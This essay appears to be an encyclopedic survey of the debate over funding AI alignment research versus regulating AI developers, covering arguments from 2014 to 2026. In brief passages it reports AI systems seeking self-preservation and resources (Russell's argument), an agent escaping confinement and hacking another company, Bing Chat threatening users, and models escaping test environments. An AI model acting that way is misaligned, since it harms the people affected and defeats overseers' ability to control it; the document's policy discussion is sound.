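# Should alignment research be funded before AI research is regulated?

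## The question and where it came from

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can fund research into making it safe, and governments can regulate the companies and universities that build it. A country can do both, and much of the disagreement is about the order. Supporters of *research first* want to fund safety research now and delay binding rules until it produces results, because they think nobody can write a good rule without knowing which safety measures work. Supporters of *early oversight* want governments to monitor AI developers and require information from them before anyone knows the right measures. A more drastic position, *restraint first*, is that AI development should slow or stop to give safety research time to succeed.

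### Terms

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a textbook example. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again, even though the programmer wanted a clean floor. Capability research, by contrast, is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever they are used for.

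Controls are safety measures that a rule could require of developers, such as a test before release, a training method or a limit on use. Oversight, which is less demanding, means watching what developers do and making them report. A government can do this without telling them how to build anything.

What a rule applies to also matters. Rules on research and training govern what a laboratory may try to build, for instance by making it ask permission before it trains a very large system. Rules on products govern what people sell or use, such as a driverless car, a program that screens job applicants, or a weapon. Information-gathering rules require only that developers report, disclose or let inspectors in. People often use "regulating AI" to mean any of these, and some of the quarrels since 2014 come from one person attacking rules on research while another defends a different kind of rule.

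### 2014: Musk's warning and Russell's reply

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He guessed that AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's report *Elon Musk*. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, published the remarks along with his comparison of AI developers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Musk's only stated reason for oversight was that people might otherwise do "something very foolish". He did not say what the overseers would examine or what they could forbid.

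Three weeks later, in *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) disagreed with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking on Edge, a website for debate among scientists and writers. Lanier summed up their position as a demand that someone stop the machines, and he thought it was a distraction. He asked readers to imagine a cheap 3-D-printed drone that can kill a person. He argued that it makes no difference whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI program send out such drones, so policy should deal with the device that does the harm. His argument supports rules on products and rejects any worry about the algorithms.

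Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote one of the replies. He was worried about a system that makes very good decisions in the service of a badly specified goal, rather than about machine consciousness. If the goal leaves out some of the things people care about, a system that optimises for it will often push those things to extreme values, because nothing in the goal counts against doing so. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with the task.

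He then addressed regulation in one sentence, writing that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research and that, given the potential benefits of AI, such regulation seemed "both infeasible and misdirected". He argued that the field should instead change its own goals and aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", much as fusion researchers treat containment of the reaction as part of their job. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reposted the passage as a description of its own position.

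Russell's sentence is only about basic research, and it leaves open whether governments should regulate products or require developers to report. It does not really answer Musk, who had asked for oversight and had not mentioned basic research. The only reason Russell gave was the size of the benefits. That may explain why governments would be unwilling to restrict the research, and perhaps why they would be wrong to, but it is different from the argument that rules must wait until researchers know what to put in them.

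### 2015: the open letter and the first grants

Russell's proposal that the field change its goals had a public following within two months. By 11 January 2015 more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter supporting such work, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the count later passed 8,000. The signatories included Russell, Hawking, Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston think tank then about a year old. Its signatories recommended more research on keeping increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but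 took no position on regulation.

The longer document behind the letter, which Russell and colleagues wrote under the same title, sorts the technical work by the ways in which a system can fail:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not still do something unwanted. The vacuum cleaner could pass verification and fail here.
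- Security means keeping outsiders from tampering with the system.
- Control means making sure that people can still correct the system once it is running.

The document treats regulation as another subject to study. Russell and colleagues ask which policies are worth considering and how to judge them. They suggest tests such as whether anyone can verify compliance, whether a state can enforce the policy, whether it lowers risk without stifling useful development, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. They mention an existing proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, but only as one way for governments to bring in expertise.

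They justify the spending by comparing it to home insurance. A household buys a policy without expecting a fire, and a modest research budget likewise makes sense if the probability of very capable AI is merely "non-negligible". Because the comparison depends on the budget being modest, it doesn't automatically apply to rules on research, which could cause far greater losses than an insurance premium if they blocked something valuable.

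Musk supplied the first large sum, $10 million for a grants programme that the Future of Life Institute would run, which CSER (2015) announced on 15 January. Most of it was for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk said he gave because so many leading researchers were calling AI safety important. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that some 300 applicants requested about $100 million in total, and that reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams and awarded about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*), about 7% of what applicants had originally requested. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000 to the round. The institute kept the programme's remaining $4 million or so for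 whichever areas proved most promising.

Three of the winning projects were about how an AI system might learn what people prefer by watching what they do. Another was about making systems explain their decisions, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, received money to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, $1.5 million, about a fifth of the round, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, and Kumar describes its subject as policy relevant to AI. The school's announcement includes a warning about the dangers of "unregulated and unconstrained development". So the first big donation to alignment research also paid people to think about regulation. Musk made it three months after saying that he leaned towards oversight,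 and he does not seem to have regarded alignment research and regulation as rivals.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015) examined how far researchers disagreed about AI risk. Journalists had been writing that people who actually build AI do not share Musk's fears. Alexander listed eminent researchers who did, but warned against reading the list as one side of a feud. The sceptics he had read kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that calls to ban AI research were foolish. He agreed with both points and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his account, both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary work, without a panic or a ban.

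Alexander's best evidence came from the sceptics. LeCun thought the scenario "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but he also wanted precautionary measures, guidelines and ethics panels, modelled on the bioethics panels that preceded the wide use of genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought even a small chance of disaster was worth some time and effort. Alexander concluded that the remaining dispute was over when to start preparing, which depended largely on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to deal with the problem when it arrived. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, shared the comparison with the Future of Life Institute's readers as a sign that there was less controversy than one might expect.

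Alexander picked the worried researchers because they had spoken out strongly, so his list cannot show how common their view was. He also compared the camps on research and on bans, the two ends of the range of responses, but not on government oversight, which lies somewhere between them.

### 2017: an agency that looks before it rules

The 2015 agreement broke down over that middle ground. On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). Normally, he said, bad things happen, the public protests, and years later the government sets up an agency despite the industry's objections. He argued that society could tolerate that delay for cars, aircraft and food because they harmed some people and not civilisation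 as a whole.

His second argument was about competition. He said a company that does not race to build AI will be crushed by one that does, so no company can slow down alone. He wanted regulators to make "all the teams in the game" pause until the regulators were convinced that it was safe to go on. Earlier in the same talk, according to the transcript at The Singju Post, he told the governors that "regulations are immortal" unless somebody kills them. His example was the old rule in many states that a person with a lantern had to walk ahead of every motor car.

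Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised to hear anyone propose regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more receptive. He took from the talk a political reason to regulate early, since regulating an established industry means taking something away from people who already have it.

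Musk told the doubters that government should begin by gaining "insight" into the state of research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. The new agency would learn about the field first and make rules afterwards, Tim Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Musk expected AI companies to "squawk" about lost innovation but doubted that they would leave the country. On a Tesla earnings call in early August, he said that insight "is different from oversight" and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI (Korosec 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). He seems to have used "oversight" to mean the power to set rules. In the wider sense of the word, a government that makes companies show it what they are doing already oversees them.

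The two things he had asked for that summer are hard to reconcile. One was an agency that only gathers information, which is a form of early oversight and can start work without knowing which controls are effective. The other was a pause, which is closer to restraint first. A regulator who holds every laboratory back until it has proved its system safe needs a test of safety, and in 2017 nobody had a good one for advanced AI.

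Computer scientists and writers objected in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Two of them, Oren Etzioni and Toby Walsh, had signed the same open letter as Musk. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Instead of a new regulator, he wanted public education and research on "AI guardians", systems that monitor other AI systems. Walsh, a professor in Sydney, favored research first for advanced AI, and expected researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by the time superintelligence arrived. But he wanted government to regulate "the stupid AI we have today" at once, citing biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the loss of privacy. Martin Ford, who writes about automation and jobs, thought restrictions would make the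 United States lose its race with China.

Ducey's objection is strong against the pause but much weaker against an agency that gathers information, since such an agency exists to find out what it is dealing with. Walsh and Ford relied heavily on predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Most of the 300 researchers in Walsh's survey thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and Ford thought the danger was probably 30 to 50 years away or more. Waiting does little harm with that much time, but if there were much less, their case for leaving advanced AI alone would have needed other support.

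In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published twelve days after the governors' meeting, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) gave the Future of Life Institute's reading of it. They thought reporters had focused on the talk of extinction and missed what Musk called "the right order of business" for the agency, which was to understand the state of AI activity and then regulate for public safety. They agreed that awareness among officials had to come first, wanted officials to learn how more safety research could help, and did not think the problem could be left to a small group of researchers. But they were milder than Musk and did not take up his call for a pause. They set aside whether regulations would be good or bad, in favour of laying "the foundations for constructive regulation in the future". They also did not say how officials would learn what went on inside private companies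 if no law obliged the companies to tell them.

### What has changed since

Years after Musk proposed an agency, it still did not exist. Fortune (2023) reported that after a US Senate forum in September 2023, he thought one was likely. At the same forum, the head of IBM opposed the licences that other companies favoured. In its 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked only for research. In September 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

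By late 2026, highly capable AI systems are in wide use, and evidence of the danger now includes incidents as well as forecasts. Semafor reported that in July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI described an AI agent that had escaped its confinement and hacked another AI company, and said OpenAI had stopped training the model. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to "pace the frontier" and buy time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. Bills that would regulate developers of the most advanced systems are now before the US Congress.

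## The case for funding research first

Doug Ducey's complaint in 2017, that Musk wanted to regulate AI before anyone knew what they were dealing with, contains most of the case for research first. Its defenders rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their writings, it has five premises:

- A rule is useful only if the people who write it know which controls work.
- For advanced AI, nobody knows this yet.
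- Research is how people will find out.
- Research money does little harm if it goes to the wrong projects.
- There is time to wait for the results.

If all five premises hold, governments and donors should fund safety research now, and governments should delay binding rules until the research shows what those rules should require. The first three premises are enough to justify the funding: nobody knows which controls work, research can find out, and wrong guesses do little harm. But someone who accepts these three could still want strict rules immediately. Delaying the rules is justified only if rules written in ignorance would be useless or harmful, and no disaster will happen before the research produces results.

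Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Supporters of early oversight say rules can be useful before anyone knows which controls work. A duty to report accidents, for example, can help even when nobody knows how to prevent them. Supporters of restraint first tend to agree that the controls are unknown, but deny that there is time to find them before acting. The economist Noah Smith, who takes no side, connects not knowing with slowing down in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (2026). He writes that nobody really knows which precautions will be sufficient, and then that slowing development could conceivably buy time for better ones. Some who want restraint also deny that misdirected money is harmless, because safety research can make AI systems more capable. Others expect most of the knowledge to come from using AI systems rather than from studying them. Walsh evidently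 thought people already knew enough about biased algorithms and autonomous weapons to begin regulating them.

### Starting before the danger is close

*Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) gives the plainest reason for starting research early. Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote it in reply to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea. In December 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who tout an AI apocalypse and, separately, the campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". The reply appeared before ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the public vote.

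ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, had written that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark answered that even if it was, "the toughest and most crucial questions may take decades to answer". If the answers take 30 years and superhuman AI arrives in 40, researchers have to start within ten years. To refute this argument, Atkinson would have had to show that the research will be quick, or that later researchers will do it so much better that the early work is wasted.

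The same calculation weakens the case for delaying regulation. If legislators wait 30 years for the answers and then take five years to write a law, the law arrives in year 35, which is just in time. If the AI arrives in year 20 instead, the law is 15 years late. So the longer the research might take, the stronger the case for starting it without making regulation wait for the results. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* reports that speakers at an ITIF panel earlier in 2015, where Russell and Atkinson both spoke, gave estimates for superhuman AI ranging from 5 to 150 years. Anyone who takes that range seriously has good reason to begin research but can't count on having time to finish it before writing rules.

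Russell and Tegmark wrote that they aimed to keep AI research going, not to slow it, but they did not argue for delaying regulation. They warned that a visible failure of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence and slow the field anyway. In the same reply, they defended a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, comparing it to the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which had not stopped biology or chemistry from flourishing. A government can ban a weapon without knowing how to make it safe, so in this case they did not think a rule had to wait for research. By February 2026, Tegmark was urging lawmakers to write safety red lines into law.

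Atkinson disagreed with them less than the award suggests. According to ITIF, he agreed at the panel that people should already be working to build safety precautions into AI. But he worried that too much talk of doomsday would dry up research funds or cause a backlash.

Russell and Tegmark replied that the AI field had enjoyed more investment than ever since the debate heated up. They were right about the money, but their main example was the newly founded OpenAI, whose billion dollars they counted as an investment in "beneficial AI research". OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. It is hard to say how much that did for safety, but a donor in 2015 who thought misdirected safety money would simply be wasted was overlooking the possibility that it could advance AI capabilities.

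Nate Soares made a related case for starting early in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015. He had just become head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One reader asked about an essay by Peter Hurford, who was sceptical of charitable causes without a proven record. Soares asked readers to imagine somebody in 1942, while Manhattan Project physicists were working out how to build an atom bomb, suggesting that work start on nuclear containment so that people could later use the energy. He thought it would be silly to call that speculative when other people were already building the thing that needed containing. He thought AI was in the same position, with billions of dollars a year going into making it more capable. To disagree, he argued, one would have to believe that AI will never work or that it will be safe by default,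 and he found both "pretty flimsy".

This is a good argument for trying, but a weaker one for expecting early work to succeed. The physicists of 1942 knew which reaction they would have to contain, whereas Soares's institute did not know how an advanced AI system would be built. He said that it worked with "very limited toy models". Its research agenda was organized around things it had no idea how to do, including corrigibility, which means getting a system to let people correct it.

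Soares had two answers to this. If any single team will probably fail, donors should fund several. And mathematicians have a good record of laying foundations for new fields, as Andrey Kolmogorov did for probability. Soares also suspected that people are much better at making technical progress in an unexplored field than at deliberately steering a complicated society. He offered this as an impression and said he would like to see someone measure it, but if true, it is a reason to prefer research to policy.

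Yet when another reader asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, Soares named policy work and international coordination. He said that knowing how to build an aligned AI is not enough, because somebody still has to build it, perhaps during an arms race. His comparison with 1942 leaves out that problem. The physicists in 1942 worked on a government project, so the government did not need a law to find out what they were doing.

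### Not knowing what to require

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has been the most persistent defender of the claim that useful rules require knowledge nobody has. In *The case for federally funded AI research*, an early 2024 op-ed in The Hill, he argued that it was too early for "prescriptive legislation". Many of the harms people feared, such as cybercrime and defamation, were already illegal, and he thought AI-designed bioweapons were too speculative to legislate about. Researchers could not explain how even small models learn or why they fail, and could not predict what the next model could do.

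His example was memorisation. The New York Times had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT memorises the newspaper's articles, but academics had a poor understanding of when or how often models do this. A legislator who wanted to ban memorisation could not have known whether any company could comply.

Ball therefore wanted Congress to pay for public research into interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), alignment and safety. He warned that grants alone would make things worse, because academics lacked GPUs, the chips on which AI research runs, and more money to compete for the same chips would not help them. He wanted the government to build computing centres and require everyone who used them to publish. He also asked for transparency in AI systems, so even in this early version of his argument he was not proposing to leave companies entirely alone.

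In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball added that early rules are hard to undo. Future AI systems might continue learning after their release, either by keeping ever longer records in view while they work or by changing their own internal settings in real time. Ball thought the two methods would need completely different governance, so a government that guesses wrong might lock society into a bad arrangement. He also thought that people who impose a prediction on millions of others should be much surer of it than people who bet on it themselves.

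Ball told Wiblin that superintelligence within 20 years was 80–90% likely. He still wants to delay regulation, because he fears bad rules more than a few years without any. His argument is stronger than Walsh's and Ford's, which relied on superintelligence being decades away, because it still holds if forecasts shorten. But it depends on how the harm from bad rules compares with the harm from unregulated systems in the meantime, and he offers plausible examples but no real estimate.

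Ball wants research to come before rules that tell companies how to build AI, but he supports early oversight that only makes them show what they are doing. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In 2025, impressed by new "reasoning" models, he supported its successor, SB 53, which makes large developers disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. He told Wiblin that transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers would help in almost any future. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he still opposed government-imposed safety standards and thought they would very likely make practices worse. But he wanted outside experts to check whether companies follow their own published safety plans.

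By June 2026 Ball had a real example. *What Should Be Done*, another Hyperdimensional post, said the US government had in effect begun to license the most advanced models. It had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company would have to do to get permission. The government would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard.

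Ball's example is probably the best evidence for the claim that rules need to be based on knowledge. A government that demands proof of safety but can't say what would count as proof has imposed a ban of unknown length. But people who support restraint first want roughly that, a ban that lasts until somebody can define safety, so the example will not persuade them. It also doesn't apply to reporting rules, which a company can obey even if nobody knows how to make its models safe.

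In the same Hyperdimensional post, Ball moved away from the idea that research will supply the missing knowledge. "You cannot purely think your way to safety," he wrote, just as nobody could have invented cybersecurity when software was new. He thought people would have to learn from real use on a large scale. If he is right, a government that funds research and waits to regulate will learn little unless companies are also releasing their systems, and those releases make waiting less safe.

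Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, and an AI company has an obvious interest in the idea that safety requires wide release. By October he was its head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, had publicly dropped the claim that there is time. Writing as its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Congress should pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He accepted that the first step would be imperfect but thought that "the greater risk now is waiting too long."

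### Frazier's cycle and the history of car safety

Ball does not say how anyone would know when to stop waiting. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) proposes a "research-regulation cycle" to address this. Researchers first study the risks of a new technology. Someone turns their findings into recommendations that a legislature can use, and the legislature enacts them. The new law also funds research into the remaining questions, which starts the cycle again.

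He thought governments were doing this badly. A US Senate working group had recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but offered much vaguer plans for studying the risks, and the European Union had passed its AI Act without addressing the need for risk research.

His model is car safety in the United States. Insurers, police and local governments collect information about accidents and send it to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the federal road safety agency. Engineers there use the reports to design crash tests that expose weaknesses in cars, and publish the methods and results. Regulators then update the safety standards and reporting requirements, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

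The insurers' institute does this with a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists, most of whom have been there for decades. Frazier thinks AI needs something similar but international, with stable funding and independence from companies and governments. He doubts that rival countries would pool their chips and data in one laboratory, as European physicists did at CERN. He prefers a panel of experts that regularly reports on the state of knowledge, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

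The risk research Frazier wants to fund overlaps only partly with alignment research. Risk research, as he uses the term, looks for dangers rather than ways to prevent them. A crash test, for example, can show that a driver would die, but inventing the seat belt is separate work. This distinction matters for the claim that useful rules require knowing which controls work. A regulator can require a car to pass a crash test without knowing how to build one that does, so a reliable test might be enough.

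The history of cars, Frazier's main example, also fits the cycle less well than one would expect, because deaths and poor rules came before the research. Frazier acknowledges that the insurers' institute "came about only after the dangers of cars had been made obvious". For decades before that, people discovered the risks mostly by bad luck, and regulators wrote rules from accident reports that often left out what caused the crash or how it could have been prevented. Insurers eventually paid for crash tests because they saw that safer cars would mean fewer claims. The tests led to better laws, and the government, persuaded by evidence that those laws saved lives, then did more research ahead of the harm.

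Frazier regards this delay as the mistake to avoid, and writes that serious research would ideally have come with the Model T or before it. That is fair, and the poor early rules support his view that regulation without research tends to be bad. But the history of cars doesn't show that research will come first if governments hold back. Early car makers faced little regulation, and they did not use the time to study crashes. People who were losing money on accidents eventually paid for the research. Frazier doubts that private companies will pay for AI risk research, since it promises them little return.

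Governments may also need to pass a reporting law before the research can properly start. Crash researchers depended on accident reports, which somebody had to collect. In AI, companies hold most of the equivalent information, and Frazier notes that OpenAI had complete discretion over what it disclosed about the model behind ChatGPT. A society also can't learn this way from an accident it doesn't survive, as Musk's contrast between cars and AI implies.

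Frazier has since moved towards oversight. In December 2025 he wanted Congress to let companies try out AI under trial-and-error rules, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. By August 2026 he was writing that the most capable models "present risks that warrant heightened scrutiny", including the risk of models escaping their test environments, and that current safeguards were inadequate. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), cites recent tests by a British government institute as evidence. He now asked whether the US constitution would allow an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. This could be seen as an example of his cycle, since researchers had found a danger and he had changed his mind about what to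 do.

### Funding research because rules are blocked

Ball and Frazier addressed legislators who were free to regulate, but Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center in Berlin, assumed that governments were politically constrained. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) argued that they would not pass costly safety rules in the near future, whatever experts knew, because the public was paying little attention and politicians feared losing a race with rival countries. He proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund because he thought governments might still agree to fund research, which was cheap and could offer protection against cyberattacks or engineered pandemics, a goal that appeals to every party.

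Fox did not believe waiting was safe. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and thought companies had a reason to make themselves hard to regulate before then. They could become too important to the economy to be allowed to fail, tie themselves to the armed forces, or use AI to speed up their own research until no government could keep up.

Fox's reason for settling for research therefore holds only while legislators are unwilling to act. Ball's would apply even if they became willing, because they may still not know what to require. With frontier AI bills now before Congress, Fox's premise is already much weaker than it was in March 2025.

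The size of the fund is based on a rough calculation. Fox started with an estimate that charities, companies and universities spend at most $176 million a year on research to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He added $100 million for government AI safety institutes and rounded the total of $276 million up to $400 million, a generous upper bound on worldwide spending. That is about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists invested in AI start-ups in 2024.

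He then took 11 countries that had set up such institutes or promised to, and estimated that 1% of their annual research and development (R&D) spending would raise the world total almost tenfold. Fox gives a range for what these countries spend on R&D, from 0.65% of GDP in India to 4.93% in South Korea, but no average. An average of 3% roughly reproduces his result:

- The 11 countries have a combined GDP of about $60 trillion, and 3% of that is $1.8 trillion.
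- Governments pay for about 20% of R&D, or $360 billion.
- 1% of the government share is $3.6 billion, which is nine times $400 million.

The calculation works only if the 1% refers to government spending. One percent of all R&D spending in these countries would be $18 billion, or 45 times the current total. Spending $3.6 billion would be a ninefold increase on $400 million, but that is a deliberately high guess at current spending, and the true increase could be closer to 13-fold, based on the unrounded $276 million. Fox also counts more as alignment than many researchers would, including defences against people who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. His figures show that the money is small by government standards, but not that there are enough good researchers to spend it on or enough chips for them to use, which was Ball's worry about grants.

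Fox acknowledges that alignment may be unsolvable, or not solvable well enough. But if a major, concerted effort produced nothing, he writes, scientists could tell policymakers so, which would be important for them to know. This strengthens the case, because the funding would have some value even if every project failed. If a government learned that nobody could make very capable AI systems safe, it would have a much stronger reason to restrict them.

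But failed research is hard to interpret. If a ten-year programme produces no solution, the problem may be impossible, or the programme may have backed the wrong ideas or stopped too soon. Companies that want to continue will prefer to blame the programme. By then, on Fox's own account, those companies would also have been making themselves harder to regulate for years. A failure would change policy only if governments said in advance what the researchers should achieve and by when, and what they would do to the developers if the researchers fell short.

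## The case for early oversight

Supporters of early oversight mostly agree with Ball that nobody knows which controls will work on advanced AI. They think this is a reason to pass some rules sooner, because AI companies hold much of the information that would help answer the question, and a law can make them share it. The agency Musk proposed in 2017 was a rough version of this idea. A more careful version came out of a dispute among AI researchers about what it means to base policy on evidence.

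### A call for evidence first

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, the bill Ball opposed. Researchers were publicly disagreeing about which risks mattered, when they might appear and who should be responsible for them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) took this disagreement as a sign that the field had no agreed body of evidence. It argued that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law may do more harm than good if legislators misunderstand the danger.

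One proposal would have researchers measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It also includes a blueprint listing possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability, with a policy response for each. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help terrorists could then still agree on what to do if it does.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that transparency requirements for advanced models would help people analyse the risks, and that a registry of capable models might help too. But they wanted more study of which developers the requirements should cover and how much those developers should disclose. American and European policymakers had set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training, and Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the amounts chosen.

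Newsom vetoed the bill that month, saying that California's approach had to follow "empirical evidence and science".

### Why the evidence may never arrive

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to Newsom, the seventeen and several others who had said similar things in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a government makes evidence harder to get when it demands that evidence before passing any rule, though they don't object to evidence itself.

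Supporters of early oversight begin by arguing that AI companies have information that outside researchers lack. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so researchers elsewhere could not learn from the failure. Before 2020, developers of the most advanced systems usually released their code and methods, but companies have since become more selective about what they reveal.

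Companies also have a reason not to record evidence of a danger, because they may have to hand those records over in a lawsuit. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect may one day help an opposing attorney persuade a jury. Ford lost *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which reached a California appeals court in 1981, partly because of its own documents about a risk.

Published AI research is a skewed sample, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers study what they can measure, and it is easier to detect a language model insulting an ethnic group than subtler differences in how it describes different people. A disaster with no precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. The companies that would face regulation also fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft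 and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

A legislature that waits for good evidence therefore seems to be relying partly on people who have reasons not to supply it. Some of these biases support a disclosure law more strongly than others. A duty to report incidents would have produced an account of what went wrong with Bing Chat. It would help much less with an unprecedented disaster, since a developer can report a near miss but not a failure that nobody has seen yet.

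Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while their example of a process rule is the nutrition label. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think that the less a government knows, the sooner it should adopt process rules.

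Both groups favour transparency, but they disagree about when to draw the line. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to study where it should go first. Casper and colleagues would draw a rough line now, because a misplaced one would only make some company fill in unnecessary paperwork. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis if the line decided who may release a model. Their argument is convincing for a duty to register a large model, but less convincing for the more expensive items on their list, such as a risk assessment by outsiders.

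### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues also think that calls for more research have a bad history. In the fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies paid for slanted science and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act. To show the similarity to arguments about AI, they print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One is from a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third, about AI, is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to SB 1047.

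The best source for advocates of early oversight is S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay before he broke with the company. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

The guessing game shows that people who want delay use the same words in different decades, but it can't show that they are wrong each time. By 1965 scientists had good evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was disputing it, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe in early 2025 consisted mostly of forecasts and laboratory tests. Other people can also pick other precedents. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) begins with the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when a company announced the first life form "out of a computer". Commentators feared that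 amateurs would make new pathogens at home, but most of the amateurs turned out to be learning the basics of biotechnology.

The tobacco comparison does hold for insiders like Green. The companies employed people who understood the danger, and legislators had no way of finding out what those people knew. That is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know and for protecting employees who speak up. It has little bearing on whether a government should restrict a technology based on a forecast.

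The early work on global warming and the ozone hole is a better precedent for acting on forecasts. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Few of the resulting measurements would exist if everyone had waited for proof of the damage.

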